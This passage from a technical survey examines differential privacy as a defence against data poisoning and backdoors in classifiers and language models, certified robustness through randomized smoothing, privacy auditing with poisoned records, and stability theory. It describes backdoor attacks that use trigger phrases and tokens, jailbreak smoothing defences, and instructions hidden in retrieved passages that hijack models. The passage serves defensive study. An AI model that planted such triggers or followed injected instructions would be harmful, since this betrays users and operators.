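In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, and an Anthropic model supplied the key idea for algorithms that refute the standard conjectures about 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported in *Computational Complexity* that OpenAI then announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. None of the results in this section assumes any of these conjectures.

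The parity result assumes RP ≠ NP, which is still open. RP ≠ NP would imply P ≠ NP, and Aaronson (2026) noted in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* and earlier posts that P ≠ NP was missing from OpenAI's list of solved problems. The new 3-SAT algorithm runs in about exp(n/√log n) time on n variables, which is less than exponential but far more than polynomial.

The planted clique conjecture also stands. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not directly affect it, because exhaustive search already solves planted clique in time N^(O(log N)) and the open question is whether polynomial time is enough. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026), from September, reports no polynomial-time algorithm for sets much smaller than √N. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026), posted in November, still bases public-key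 encryption on a stronger form of the conjecture. But the sparse-mean bound needs the secret-leakage version, which the survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) lists as a separate starting assumption, so evidence for the ordinary conjecture supports the bound only indirectly.

The statistical-query limits are theorems, so new algorithms cannot refute them, but they don't rule out fast algorithms of other kinds. For example, Gaussian elimination easily learns parities without noise, although no efficient statistical-query algorithm can. Nobody has found a fast algorithm that similarly gets around the limits for robust estimation of normal means.

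The low-degree heuristic, which the Bayesian results use, also has known counterexamples. In 2025 researchers disproved a formal version of it by constructing a highly symmetric detection problem on which low-degree polynomials fail, but which can be solved much faster than the conjecture allowed. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* acknowledges such failures and argues that they generally involve algebraic or lattice structure, which its own problems lack. This defence is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence of hardness than a reduction from planted clique would be.

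## Judging private training as a defence against poisoned training data

When k training records change, group privacy limits the probability of any outcome to e^(kε) times its original value, plus the accumulated δ. This bound applies to any differentially private algorithm, including one that outputs a neural network. The outcome could be that the model misclassifies one email as harmless, or that it prints gibberish after a secret phrase.

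### Limiting the attacker's gain

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, stated the guarantee in terms of the attacker's goal. The attacker picks a cost C ≥ 0 that is low when the model does what the attacker wants. Let J(D) be the average cost over the randomness of training on D. If training is purely ε-private and D′ differs from D in k examples, then

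J(D′) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D).

The average of a non-negative cost is the integral, over all thresholds a, of the probability that the cost exceeds a. Group privacy limits how far each of those probabilities can fall, so the attacker must change at least ln(τ)/ε examples to divide the average cost by τ. At ε = 0.1, that means at least 7 examples to halve it and 47 to cut it a hundredfold. With δ > 0, the bound also requires the cost to have an upper limit, and a finite number of changes may be enough to bring the average cost to zero.

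Ma and colleagues also attacked private learners, including a ridge regression with ε = 1 that predicted the quality of 1,598 red wines. By changing 100 records, the attacker came much closer to making the model rate a poor wine as good. The attacks always did less damage than the bound allows. Ma and colleagues suggest that either the bound is loose because it doesn't take into account how the learner works, or their attacks were too weak.

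For training with normal noise, *Gaussian Differential Privacy* gives a tighter bound. With its parameter μ, using the output to distinguish two neighbouring datasets is at least as hard as using a single draw to distinguish the normal distributions N(0, 1) and N(μ, 1). If k records change, the parameter becomes kμ, so an outcome with probability β on clean data has probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) + kμ) on the poisoned data, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

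In *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, Saxena and colleagues (2026) use a closely related analysis to certify individual predictions. They fine-tuned an image classifier on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 for 8 passes, with batches of 128 and noise of 3 clipping lengths, which gives a μ of about 0.048. If 99 per cent of training runs give a test image the same label, that label keeps its majority after an attacker adds or removes up to about 48 images. Group privacy covers only 25 images when the same guarantee is written as the single pair ε = 0.15 and δ = 0.00001.

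The certificate applies to the majority vote of many trained models, not to a single model. To show with 99.9 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of runs agree, someone has to train almost 700 models and find that they all agree. Saxena and colleagues list the need to train so many models as a limitation. They also report that an earlier certificate for DP-SGD, by Shijie Liu and colleagues in 2023, did not account for sensitivity growing as more examples change.

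Useful certificates also need strong privacy. In *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023), with 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned, strengthening privacy from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.01 always improved the guarantees and reduced accuracy.

Other certificates do not use private training. According to Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, the most popular strategy is to train an ensemble of models on different parts or random samples of the data and take a vote. Their framework also adds noise to the sampled images and labels, which lets it certify against attackers who may change each image only slightly.

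### A private language model and 250 documents

*VaultGemma* (Google's VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes a language model with one billion parameters, trained from the start with DP-SGD. Its privacy guarantee, ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10, protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Two datasets are neighbours if they differ only in that one sequence contributes nothing to training in one of them. Adding a poisoned sequence therefore counts as one change, and replacing a clean sequence with a poisoned one counts as two.

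In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. Each poisoned document was a snippet of ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

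Counting each document as one record, k is 250 and e^(kε) is e^500, or about 10^217, so the bound guarantees nothing. Keeping the factor below e would require ε below 0.004. The bound is even weaker when counted in sequences, the unit VaultGemma uses. The poisoned documents average 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them fill at least 411 sequences, which gives a factor of e^822. The data pipeline could also sample one document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. Even if clean training never produced the backdoor, the accumulated δ passes 100 per cent at 13 sequences, the length of about eight poisoned documents.

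A better accounting method would not fix the guarantee. VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences. Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences each, so it drew each sequence about four times, and 411 poisoned sequences would appear about 1,680 times. In the worst case, their gradients all have the full clipped length C and point the same way, so they add up to 1,680C. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 0.614C per step, or 194C over the run, so the poison's total contribution would be 8.6 standard deviations. A certificate based only on these settings can rule out an outcome only if clean training produces it less than about once in 10^17 runs.

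The same calculation is more encouraging about what private training could achieve. Four times as much noise would reduce 8.6 to about 2.2. Under the tight bound, an outcome that occurs less than about 1 per cent of the time with clean training would then occur less than 50 per cent of the time, even with 411 poisoned sequences. The corresponding ε is about 0.03, roughly ten times the value obtained from the factor e^(kε).

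More noise would make the model worse, and VaultGemma is already much less accurate than the non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size. It answers 11 per cent of TriviaQA benchmark questions correctly, against 40 per cent for Gemma 3. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that, on topics in AI, an average of 43 per cent of the facts in VaultGemma's answers were correct, against 52 per cent for Gemma 3. Privacy is not the only cause of these gaps, because VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 training recipe.

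None of this shows that 250 documents would implant a backdoor in VaultGemma, because Souly and colleagues did not train their models privately and VaultGemma's dataset is 50 times larger than the largest they used. VaultGemma's developers prompted it with excerpts from about a million training samples and found no memorised text, so single sequences seem to have little influence. But a backdoor is a pattern that hundreds of sequences share, and private training is meant to let a model learn shared patterns.

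### Private training against real attacks

Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *Amulet*, tested private training as a defence against a backdoor in Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters. They fine-tuned the model on 67,349 short texts to classify their sentiment. In each poisoned text, they inserted the meaningless token "cf" at a random position and set the label to the attacker's choice. The table gives the share of test texts containing "cf" that the model gave the attacker's label, averaged over five runs.

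| Poisoned records | Ordinary training | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 99% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 100% | 55% | 50% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97% | 99% |

Accuracy on clean texts was 95.8 per cent without privacy or poison. It fell by at most 2.0 points at ε = 8 and 7.6 points at ε = 1.

Private training almost completely stopped the attack with 67 poisoned records but had no effect on the attack with 3,367. It worked against 67 records even though the factor e^(kε) is about 10^29 at k = 67 and ε = 1. Waheed and colleagues also tried ONION, a filter that uses a language model to find and delete out-of-place words. It held the attack's success rate to about 8 per cent at every number of poisoned records and lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. The filter suits this attack particularly well because "cf" is an odd token. The experiment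 used one fixed attack, and an attacker who knew about the private training might design a better one.

Earlier results vary with the attack. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, trained linear models and small networks with DP-SGD, often with so little noise that the privacy guarantee was trivial. DP-SGD halved the damage from randomly flipped labels and defeated a targeted attack that used a single poisoned example. It failed against one strong attack on overall accuracy, though they consider that attack unrealistic.

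Gradient measurements offer an explanation for private training's successes against poisoning. Poisoned examples produced longer gradients than clean ones, and the gradients pointed in different directions. Clipping removes this advantage in length, so the attacker has to add more examples for the same effect. A clipped mean gives the same protection against outliers, and this protection does not depend on the noise.

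*Witches' Brew* (2020) describes an attack that optimises small changes to correctly labelled images, so that the poisoned images look much like clean ones to a filter. On CIFAR-10, using private training to reduce the attack's success rate below 15 per cent lowered validation accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, found a similar trade-off for a visible trigger. They put a small patch on half of the training images in one CIFAR-10 class and relabelled them. More noise lowered both accuracy and attack success, at rates that depended on the optimiser. They also tested PATE, a private method in which models trained on separate parts of the data vote on labels for a new model. PATE resisted the backdoor mainly because splitting the data exposes each voting model to only some of the poison.

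Researchers disagree about whether differential privacy itself protects against poisoning. Razmi and colleagues cite Matthew Jagielski and Alina Oprea, who argued that it does not and that other settings of DP-SGD may explain the method's robustness. Waheed and colleagues cite one study that attributes the benefit to clipping alone and another in which private models were more vulnerable than undefended ones. Their table fits the clipping explanation fairly well, because tightening privacy from ε = 8 to ε = 1 changed the attack's success by only a few points.

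### Why the attacks fall short of the bound

In the table, raising the number of poisoned records from 6 to 673 at ε = 1 increased the attacker's success rate from 1.3 to 50 per cent, a factor of 40. Ignoring δ, a guarantee of ε = 0.0055 would permit that increase over 667 records, so the attack was about 180 times weaker per record than ε = 1 allows.

The privacy analysis of DP-SGD assumes an opponent who sees the noisy gradient at every step and whose records always produce gradients of the full clipped length in the most revealing direction. Group privacy then assumes that k records all do this together. A real attacker controls only some of the training text or images. The gradients from these examples change as the model learns, and many are short or point in directions that don't help the attack.

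New experiments are needed to tell how much of the gap comes from such limits, which apply to any attacker, and how much from weak attacks. A certificate has to cover every attack, while a measured success rate of 2 per cent shows only that the attack tested rarely succeeded.

### Poisoning as a test of privacy

The same inequality can also be used to measure privacy. Suppose an auditor trains many models on a dataset and many more on the same dataset plus one poisoned record. If a backdoor appears in 60 per cent of the second group and 2 per cent of the first, then e^ε is at least about 30, so ε is at least 3.4, ignoring δ and sampling error. With k poisoned records, the auditor divides the logarithm of the ratio by k. A successful attack proves a lower limit on ε, while the mathematical analysis of the algorithm gives an upper limit.

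Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, introduced the use of poisoning to test whether DP-SGD is more private in practice than its analysis guarantees. Ordinary backdoor attacks make poor audits because gradient clipping weakens them. *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2022) describes their attack, ClipBKD, which places the poisoned point along the direction in which the data vary least. Clean examples have little effect in that direction, so the poisoned point's effect is noticeable even after its gradient is clipped.

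Later audits came much closer to the theoretical ε. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, also chose the model's starting parameters to be as revealing as possible, which the privacy analysis allows. For models with a theoretical ε of 10, they measured an ε of at least 7.21 on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 6.95 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On the full datasets the figures were 6.48 and 4.96. The accounting for a single record is therefore not very loose when the auditor chooses the starting parameters. Much of the slack in the backdoor experiments must come from ordinary training conditions, from the attacks, or from adding up over many records.

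An audit can also expose faulty software, because a measured ε above the claimed one means that the implementation or its proof is wrong. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) encourages developers to include audits in their pipelines. A measured ε below the claimed one does not show that the implementation is correct, since the attack used in the audit may have been weak.

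Auditors measure how much the model reveals about the poisoned record itself. *Truth Serum* (2022) distinguishes this measurement from attacks in which poisoned data makes a model leak other people's records. Differential privacy limits those leaks on any dataset, including a poisoned one. An attacker can therefore ruin a private model's behaviour without weakening its privacy guarantee.

### What deep learning lacks

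Deriving a robustness guarantee from a privacy guarantee requires only the privacy guarantee and a definition of failure, so it works for neural networks, though the result may be vacuous. The theorems that turn a robust estimator into an accurate private one, and those that show the private and robust error rates match, need three things that deep learning lacks.

The equivalences need a true parameter. An estimate of a normal mean is good if it is close to the true mean μ, but a network has no single correct set of weights. For example, swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function the network computes. Average loss on new data could serve as the measure of error instead, but it can miss a backdoor entirely, because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger.

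They also need a provable error profile α(η). For the median, a fixed number of corrupted records does less harm as the sample grows. But in experiments by Souly and colleagues, an attack using 250 documents worked equally well on the smallest models, where those documents were 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens, and on the largest, where they were 0.00016 per cent. If that pattern continues, the fraction of corrupted data that ordinary training can tolerate under this attack shrinks towards zero as datasets grow.

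The third requirement is that clean training very rarely produces the bad outcome. For 411 poisoned sequences at ε = 2, group privacy gives a useful bound only if the probability of that outcome is below about 10^−357. A proof can establish a probability that small for simple estimators, but the only general method for a network is to train it repeatedly and count the failures. With four times VaultGemma's noise, the probability would need to be at most 1 per cent, but establishing even that at 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 clean training runs with no failures.

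## Certifying predictions by adding noise to the input

An attacker who cannot change the training data can still alter the inputs to a trained model. Changes to an image that are too slight for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples.

Private training does not protect a classifier against small changes to its input. Differential privacy limits how much one training record can change the learned function, but not how sharply that function varies from one input to the next. Suppose a classifier labels an image "cat" if the brightness of its first pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, is even, and "dog" if it is odd. If its designer fixed this rule without looking at any data, the classifier is perfectly private, with ε and δ both zero, yet changing that brightness by one flips the label. A classifier that always answers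 "cat" is just as private, and no change to the input can flip its label. Models that learn from data can have the same weakness. Anyone can attach the even-or-odd rule to a privately trained network without weakening its privacy guarantee, because further calculation on a private output cannot reveal more about the training records.

In practice, models trained with DP-SGD tend to be less robust to adversarial examples than the same models trained without privacy, according to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025). A bound for small networks in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) is consistent with this.

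### Treating the input as the database

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, applied differential privacy to prediction instead of training. Their method, PixelDP, treats a single input as the database and its features, such as pixel values, as the records. Two inputs x and x′ are neighbours if the ℓ2 norm of their difference (the square root of the sum of squared changes) is at most r, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

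A randomised function A gives each class k a score A_k(x) between 0 and 1, and the model predicts the class with the highest expected score. Suppose A is (ε, δ)-private for neighbouring inputs. Scores cannot exceed 1, so the argument that bounded a poisoning attacker's average cost gives

E[A_k(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[A_k(x′)] + δ,

and the same holds with x and x′ swapped. Let k be the top class at x and i any other class. Then

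E[A_k(x′)] ≥ (E[A_k(x)] − δ)/e^ε and E[A_i(x′)] ≤ e^ε · E[A_i(x)] + δ.

Class k stays ahead on x′ if its lower bound exceeds the upper bound for every other class. Rearranging gives the certificate:

E[A_k(x)] > e^(2ε) · max over i ≠ k of E[A_i(x)] + (1 + e^ε)δ.

If an input passes this test, no change of length up to r can alter the prediction. The inequality already accounts for δ, so δ is not a probability that the certificate fails. The only uncertainty comes from estimating the expected scores by running the network many times with fresh noise.

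The noise can go into the image or into the output of an early layer, as long as the designer knows how much the layers before the noise can amplify a change to the image. The guarantee also covers everything computed after the noise. To defend Google's Inception-v3 image classifier without altering its structure, Lecuyer and colleagues added the noise inside a small separate network, trained to reproduce its input, and placed it in front of the classifier. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the defended model had a certified accuracy of 60 per cent for changes of length up to 0.1. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classified correctly and that also passed the certification test. The noise lowered ordinary accuracy by 8.5 percentage points.

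### From 0.28 to 1.16

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found a much larger radius for the simplest version of this construction. Randomised smoothing takes any classifier, adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input, and returns the class the classifier outputs most often. Suppose σ is 0.5 and, under the noise, the top class has probability 0.99 and the runner-up 0.01.

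For the privacy argument, the standard rule is that normal noise with standard deviation σ gives (ε, δ)-privacy for a change of length r if σ = r√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε and ε is at most 1. Substituting this into the certificate and maximizing the radius over ε gives ε = 1 and δ of about 0.25. This δ would be far too large for protecting personal records, but here it is only a term in an inequality. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5/√(2 ln(1.25/0.246)), or about 0.28.

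Cohen and colleagues instead looked for the classifier that is easiest to fool among all those with the same probabilities. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the classical result on the best test between two distributions, it has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. Since 99 per cent of the noise around x falls on the near side, the boundary lies 2.33σ from x. Moving the input by r towards it lowers the top class's probability to Φ(2.33 − r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The top class keeps its majority until r reaches 2.33σ, or 1.16. In general, with probabilities p_A and p_B for the top class and the runner-up, the radius is

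r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This bound is the best possible given only the two probabilities. For any change longer than the bound, some classifier has the same probabilities at x but a different smoothed prediction after the change. The formula uses no other information about the classifier, so the method applies to any model without modification, a property that *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls "model-agnostic".

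The privacy argument falls short partly because the standard rule for normal noise is loose and applies only up to ε = 1. With the exact trade-off between ε and δ for normal noise, the certified radius rises to about 0.66. The rest of the gap comes from bounding both classes with a single pair (ε, δ). At r = 0.66, the certificate allows the top class's probability to fall from 0.99 to 0.50. Some events lose that much probability when the noise shifts by 0.66, but an event that starts at 0.99 can fall only to 0.84.

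Gaussian differential privacy removes both losses because it describes the noise by a whole curve instead of a single pair (ε, δ). Adding normal noise to two inputs at distance r gives the parameter μ = r/σ. The bound used earlier for poisoned records then shows that an outcome with probability 0.01 at x has probability at most Φ(−2.33 + r/σ) at x′. For σ = 0.5, this stays below one half until r reaches 1.16. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to recover the full radius of Cohen and colleagues, who had dropped the name PixelDP because their proof did not involve differential privacy.

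### Defences with several steps

Privacy theory also has rules for adding up losses over a sequence of steps, each of which may depend on the results of earlier ones. If a defence looks at the input several times, with noise σ₁, σ₂ and so on, Lyu and colleagues prove that its certified radius is the one for a single look with noise

σ = 1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …).

Averaging several independent noisy copies of the input would give exactly this noise level, so letting later steps adapt to earlier ones does not shrink the certified radius.

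Their image classifier works in two steps. The first uses a noisy copy of the image to form a mask marking which pixels seem relevant, and the second uses a noisy copy of the masked image. If the overall noise level is σ = 0.5 and the first step uses σ₁ = 1, the second uses σ₂ = 0.58. If the mask keeps only a quarter of the pixels, the second step needs half as much noise, or 0.29. This reduction works only against attackers who may change every pixel by a small fixed amount, because masking removes most of the pixels where such a change can act. An attacker with a limit on the total length of the change could put all of it into the remaining pixels. On benchmarks designed to reward this kind of adaptation, ordinary accuracy rose by 1 to 15 percentage points. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points.

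Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, extend the accounting to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. The defence starts from pure noise and steers each step towards the true input until it has used up a privacy budget fixed in advance. The noise in each step hides the steering. With noise of 1.5 and 2.0, the defence certified the correct label, for at least a tiny radius, on 46.8 and 32.0 per cent of ImageNet photographs, against 38.4 and 26.8 per cent for a simpler method that removes the noise in a single step. When no certificate was required, the two methods were much closer, with 57.2 and 46.8 per cent correct against 55.2 and 46.8 per cent. The test used only 250 images, and DensePure, another multi-step method, certified only three fewer of them at the lower noise level and two fewer at the higher.

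The same rules for adding up losses can cover an attacker who both poisons the training data and perturbs the test input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* certifies predictions against this combined attack.

### Current certified accuracies

The main alternative to smoothing is a network whose output cannot change by more than its input does. A single run then gives an exact certificate, because the top class's lead sets a minimum distance that an attacker must move the input to change the prediction. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales this design to between one and two billion parameters. The table compares its best results with those of the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, which are seven years older and use far smaller networks.

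| Dataset and method | Ordinary accuracy | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues, σ = 0.5 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| ImageNet, Hu and colleagues | 41.0% | 1.0 | 22.4% |
| ImageNet, Hu and colleagues | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues, σ = 0.25 | 77% | 0.25 | 61% |
| CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | 0.28 | 68.6% |

On ImageNet at radius 1, even the old smoothed classifier has much higher certified accuracy than the new exact method. On CIFAR-10 at small radii, the exact method is now more accurate, helped by synthetic training images from a diffusion model. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of exact methods, cites a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 per cent to certified accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 model without a certificate withstands known attacks on 74 per cent of images. Its developers' scaling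 law suggests that raising this to about 90 per cent would take roughly a billion times as much computation.

Some recent certified accuracies are much higher but rely on an approximation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 86.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 for changes whose absolute values add up to at most 0.5, and 81.0 per cent for a limit of 3, compared with 69.8 and 29.2 per cent for the best earlier smoothing method in its comparison. The new method calculates class probabilities largely from a linear approximation of the network near each input, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. However, the certificate is only as reliable as that approximation, whereas Cohen and colleagues sample the network itself.

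### The cost of noise and repetition

More noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, ordinary accuracy fell from 67 per cent at σ = 0.25 to 44 per cent at σ = 1. The classifier that Shpilevskiy and colleagues defended scores 88.6 per cent on clean images, but at σ = 1 their defence and its rivals all scored 70 per cent or less before any attack. The noise is also far larger than the changes it protects against. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each has 150,528 coordinates, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 194, against a radius of 1.16. The classifier also has to be trained on noisy images. Lecuyer and colleagues found that certified accuracy fell close to zero when they left the noise out of training.

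Certification needs many runs because the class probabilities are unknown. If 99 of 100 noisy copies give the top class, the lower limit on its true probability, at 99.9 per cent confidence, is only about 0.91, which cuts the radius in the worked case from 1.16 to 0.67. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 seconds on one graphics processor. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) shows this ceiling on handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify than photographs. At σ = 0.25, where the ceiling is about 0.95, the methods it lists certify between 69 and 97 per cent of digits at radius 0.75, and none at radius 1.

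Predicting without a certificate takes less computation. With 100 noisy copies of each ImageNet photograph, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per photograph and classified 65 per cent correctly, while the procedure declined to answer for 12 per cent. An attacker can cause more of these refusals. A change slightly shorter than the certified radius can bring the two leading classes almost level, and the procedure will then often decline to answer even though the smoothed prediction has not changed.

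### Changes outside the radius

A radius of 1 covers an attack that changes one pixel value by the full 255 steps, 100 values by 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. It gives much less protection when the attacker changes every value. In the worked case, a change of length 1.16 spread evenly over 150,528 values moves each by 0.003, less than one step out of 255. Lyu and colleagues cite proofs that this loss of a factor of √d in d dimensions is unavoidable for a large family of noise distributions.

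Many harmless changes to an image are far larger than any certified radius. Brightening a photograph by 2 per cent of the full range changes it by a length of nearly 8, although no person would label it differently. Rotating or shifting an object can change the image even more. Lecuyer and colleagues limit their claims to attacks with a bounded norm and note that other kinds exist. A certificate also covers only the stability of a prediction, so a smoothed classifier can receive one for a wrong label.

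### Language models

Text lacks a suitable measure of distance. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that normal noise is ill-defined for tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary. Distance could be measured by counting changed tokens, but inserting "not" reverses a sentence's meaning with one token, while a paraphrase can replace nearly all the tokens and keep the meaning. Privacy researchers face the same difficulty with prompts. According to *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026), language has no universal unit for sensitive information, and noise may replace the name of a medicine with that of a similar drug.

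In 2023, Alexander Robey, Eric Wong, Hamed Hassani and George Pappas proposed SmoothLLM, which adapts smoothing to defend against jailbreaks, prompts that lead a model to ignore its safety rules. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes how the defence makes several copies of a prompt, alters each at random, and combines the model's answers. If each altered copy of an attack still works 20 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 copies will work only about 1 per cent of the time.

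The original certificate for smoothing against jailbreaks is much weaker than the one for images, because it assumes that the attack is fragile. It requires a jailbreak to fail whenever k or more of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds. For two kinds of attack, the success rate declined exponentially as more characters changed, rather than dropping to zero. The paper assumes only that the attack fails with some minimum probability after k changes, and estimates the decline from data. Neither guarantee covers an attacker who finds a prompt that withstands changes better than assumed. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses smoothing defences in general theoretically and presents a method that works on closed models and resisted attacks adapted to it.

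*DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) does not need a distance between texts. The operator marks part of the model's context as untrusted, such as a passage that a search tool has retrieved. Two contexts are neighbours if they differ only in whether they include the marked part.

1. Run the model without the marked text to get a baseline distribution q over the next token.
2. Run it with the marked text to get a distribution p.
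3. Mix them as λp + (1 − λ)q, with the largest λ that keeps the mixture within a fixed divergence of q.
4. Draw the token from the mixture.

The divergence is the Rényi divergence of order 2, the logarithm of the average squared ratio between the two distributions, averaged under the second. With a limit of 0.01, a token that has probability 1 per cent without the marked text can have at most about 2 per cent with it. The limits for each token add up over the answer. Over 100 tokens, an output with probability 0.01 per cent can rise to at most 1.3 per cent. Over 900 tokens, the maximum length in the experiments, it could rise to 90 per cent, so the guarantee is useful only for short answers.

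In one test, an instruction hidden in a single retrieved passage hijacked an undefended model at least 90 per cent of the time. With the defence, it never succeeded at limits of 0.001, 0.01 or 1.0. The limit of 1.0 is too loose to guarantee this, because it allows a token's probability to rise from 1 to 14 per cent. The attack's failure at that limit therefore reflects the particular attack tested.

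Strict limits also remove most of the benefit of including the marked text. Thareja and colleagues had a seven-billion-parameter model paraphrase European court judgments. Its perplexity, where lower is better, was 1.03 with the full text and 1.46 with the sensitive parts deleted. It was 1.459 at a limit of 0.01, almost the same as deletion, and 1.426 at a limit of 0.10. The guarantee depends on someone marking the right text, and it does not cover attacks that a user types directly into the prompt.

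## Converting between privacy, replicability and generalization

Randomised smoothing and DP-Fusion, like differential privacy, belong to a family of guarantees that learning theorists call algorithmic stability. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) describes stability as a limit on how much an algorithm's output can change when one of its inputs changes. Versions of stability differ in how they measure the change in output and in how much of the data may change.

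| Guarantee | What changes | What must stay close | On which data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform stability | One record | The loss on any new example | Every dataset |
| Differential privacy | One record | The output distribution | Every dataset |
| Contamination robustness | Up to ηn records, chosen by an adversary | The estimate, to the truth | Typical samples |
| Generalization | The data used to score the output, from the sample to the population | The score | Typical samples |
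| Perfect generalization | The whole sample, drawn afresh | The output distribution | Typical samples |
| Replicability | The whole sample, drawn afresh | The exact output, with the random bits held fixed | Typical samples |

Empirical sensitivity combines features of privacy and robustness.

### Private answers generalize

Suppose an analyst asks what share of a population has some property, and the data holder answers with the share in the sample. If the analyst fixes k questions in advance, about ln(k)/α² records are enough to keep every answer within α of the truth. This guarantee no longer holds if the analyst chooses questions after seeing earlier answers.

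For example, suppose an analyst asks about 10,000 random properties, each true of half the population, and notes whether "yes" or "no" is slightly more common for each in a sample of 100,000 people. The analyst then asks what share of people give the sample's more common answer on most of the properties. That share is one half in the population but about 0.60 in the sample. Because of attacks like this, plain averages need about k/α² records to answer k adaptively chosen questions to within error α.

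Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, proved that private answers prevent this kind of overfitting. Let q be the question the analyst ends up asking, a function that gives each record a value between 0 and 1. The analyst sees the data only through private answers, so the choice of q is itself private. Let x be a record in the sample and x′ a fresh one from the population. If the analysis had used x′ in place of x, the distribution of q would hardly change, and x would then be a fresh record that played no part in choosing q. So

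E[q(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[q(x′)] + δ.

The left side is the expected average of q over the sample, and the expectation on the right is its average over the population. At ε = 0.1, the sample average exceeds the population average by at most about 0.105 in expectation. Applying the inequality to 1 − q limits the gap in the other direction.

A bound on the expected gap still allows occasional large errors. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, bound the probability of such errors with a thought experiment. An imaginary monitor runs about 1/β copies of the analysis on separate samples and picks the question with the largest gap. If each copy produced a bad question with probability well above β, the monitor would nearly always find one. But the monitor is also private, so its question must generalize. The resulting theorem is that if a mechanism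 is (α, αβ)-private and its answers are within α of the sample values, they are also within a constant times α of the population values, except with probability of order β. Adding independent noise to each answer then takes about √k/α² records, compared with √k/α^2.5 in the earlier analysis by Dwork and colleagues.

The gain appears only in large samples. With 100,000 records, making 10,000 answers (0.1, 0.000001)-private requires adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.037 to each, which is a third of the error that the attack causes. With ten million records, the same amount of noise makes 100 million answers equally private, while the attack on plain averages needs about a million answers.

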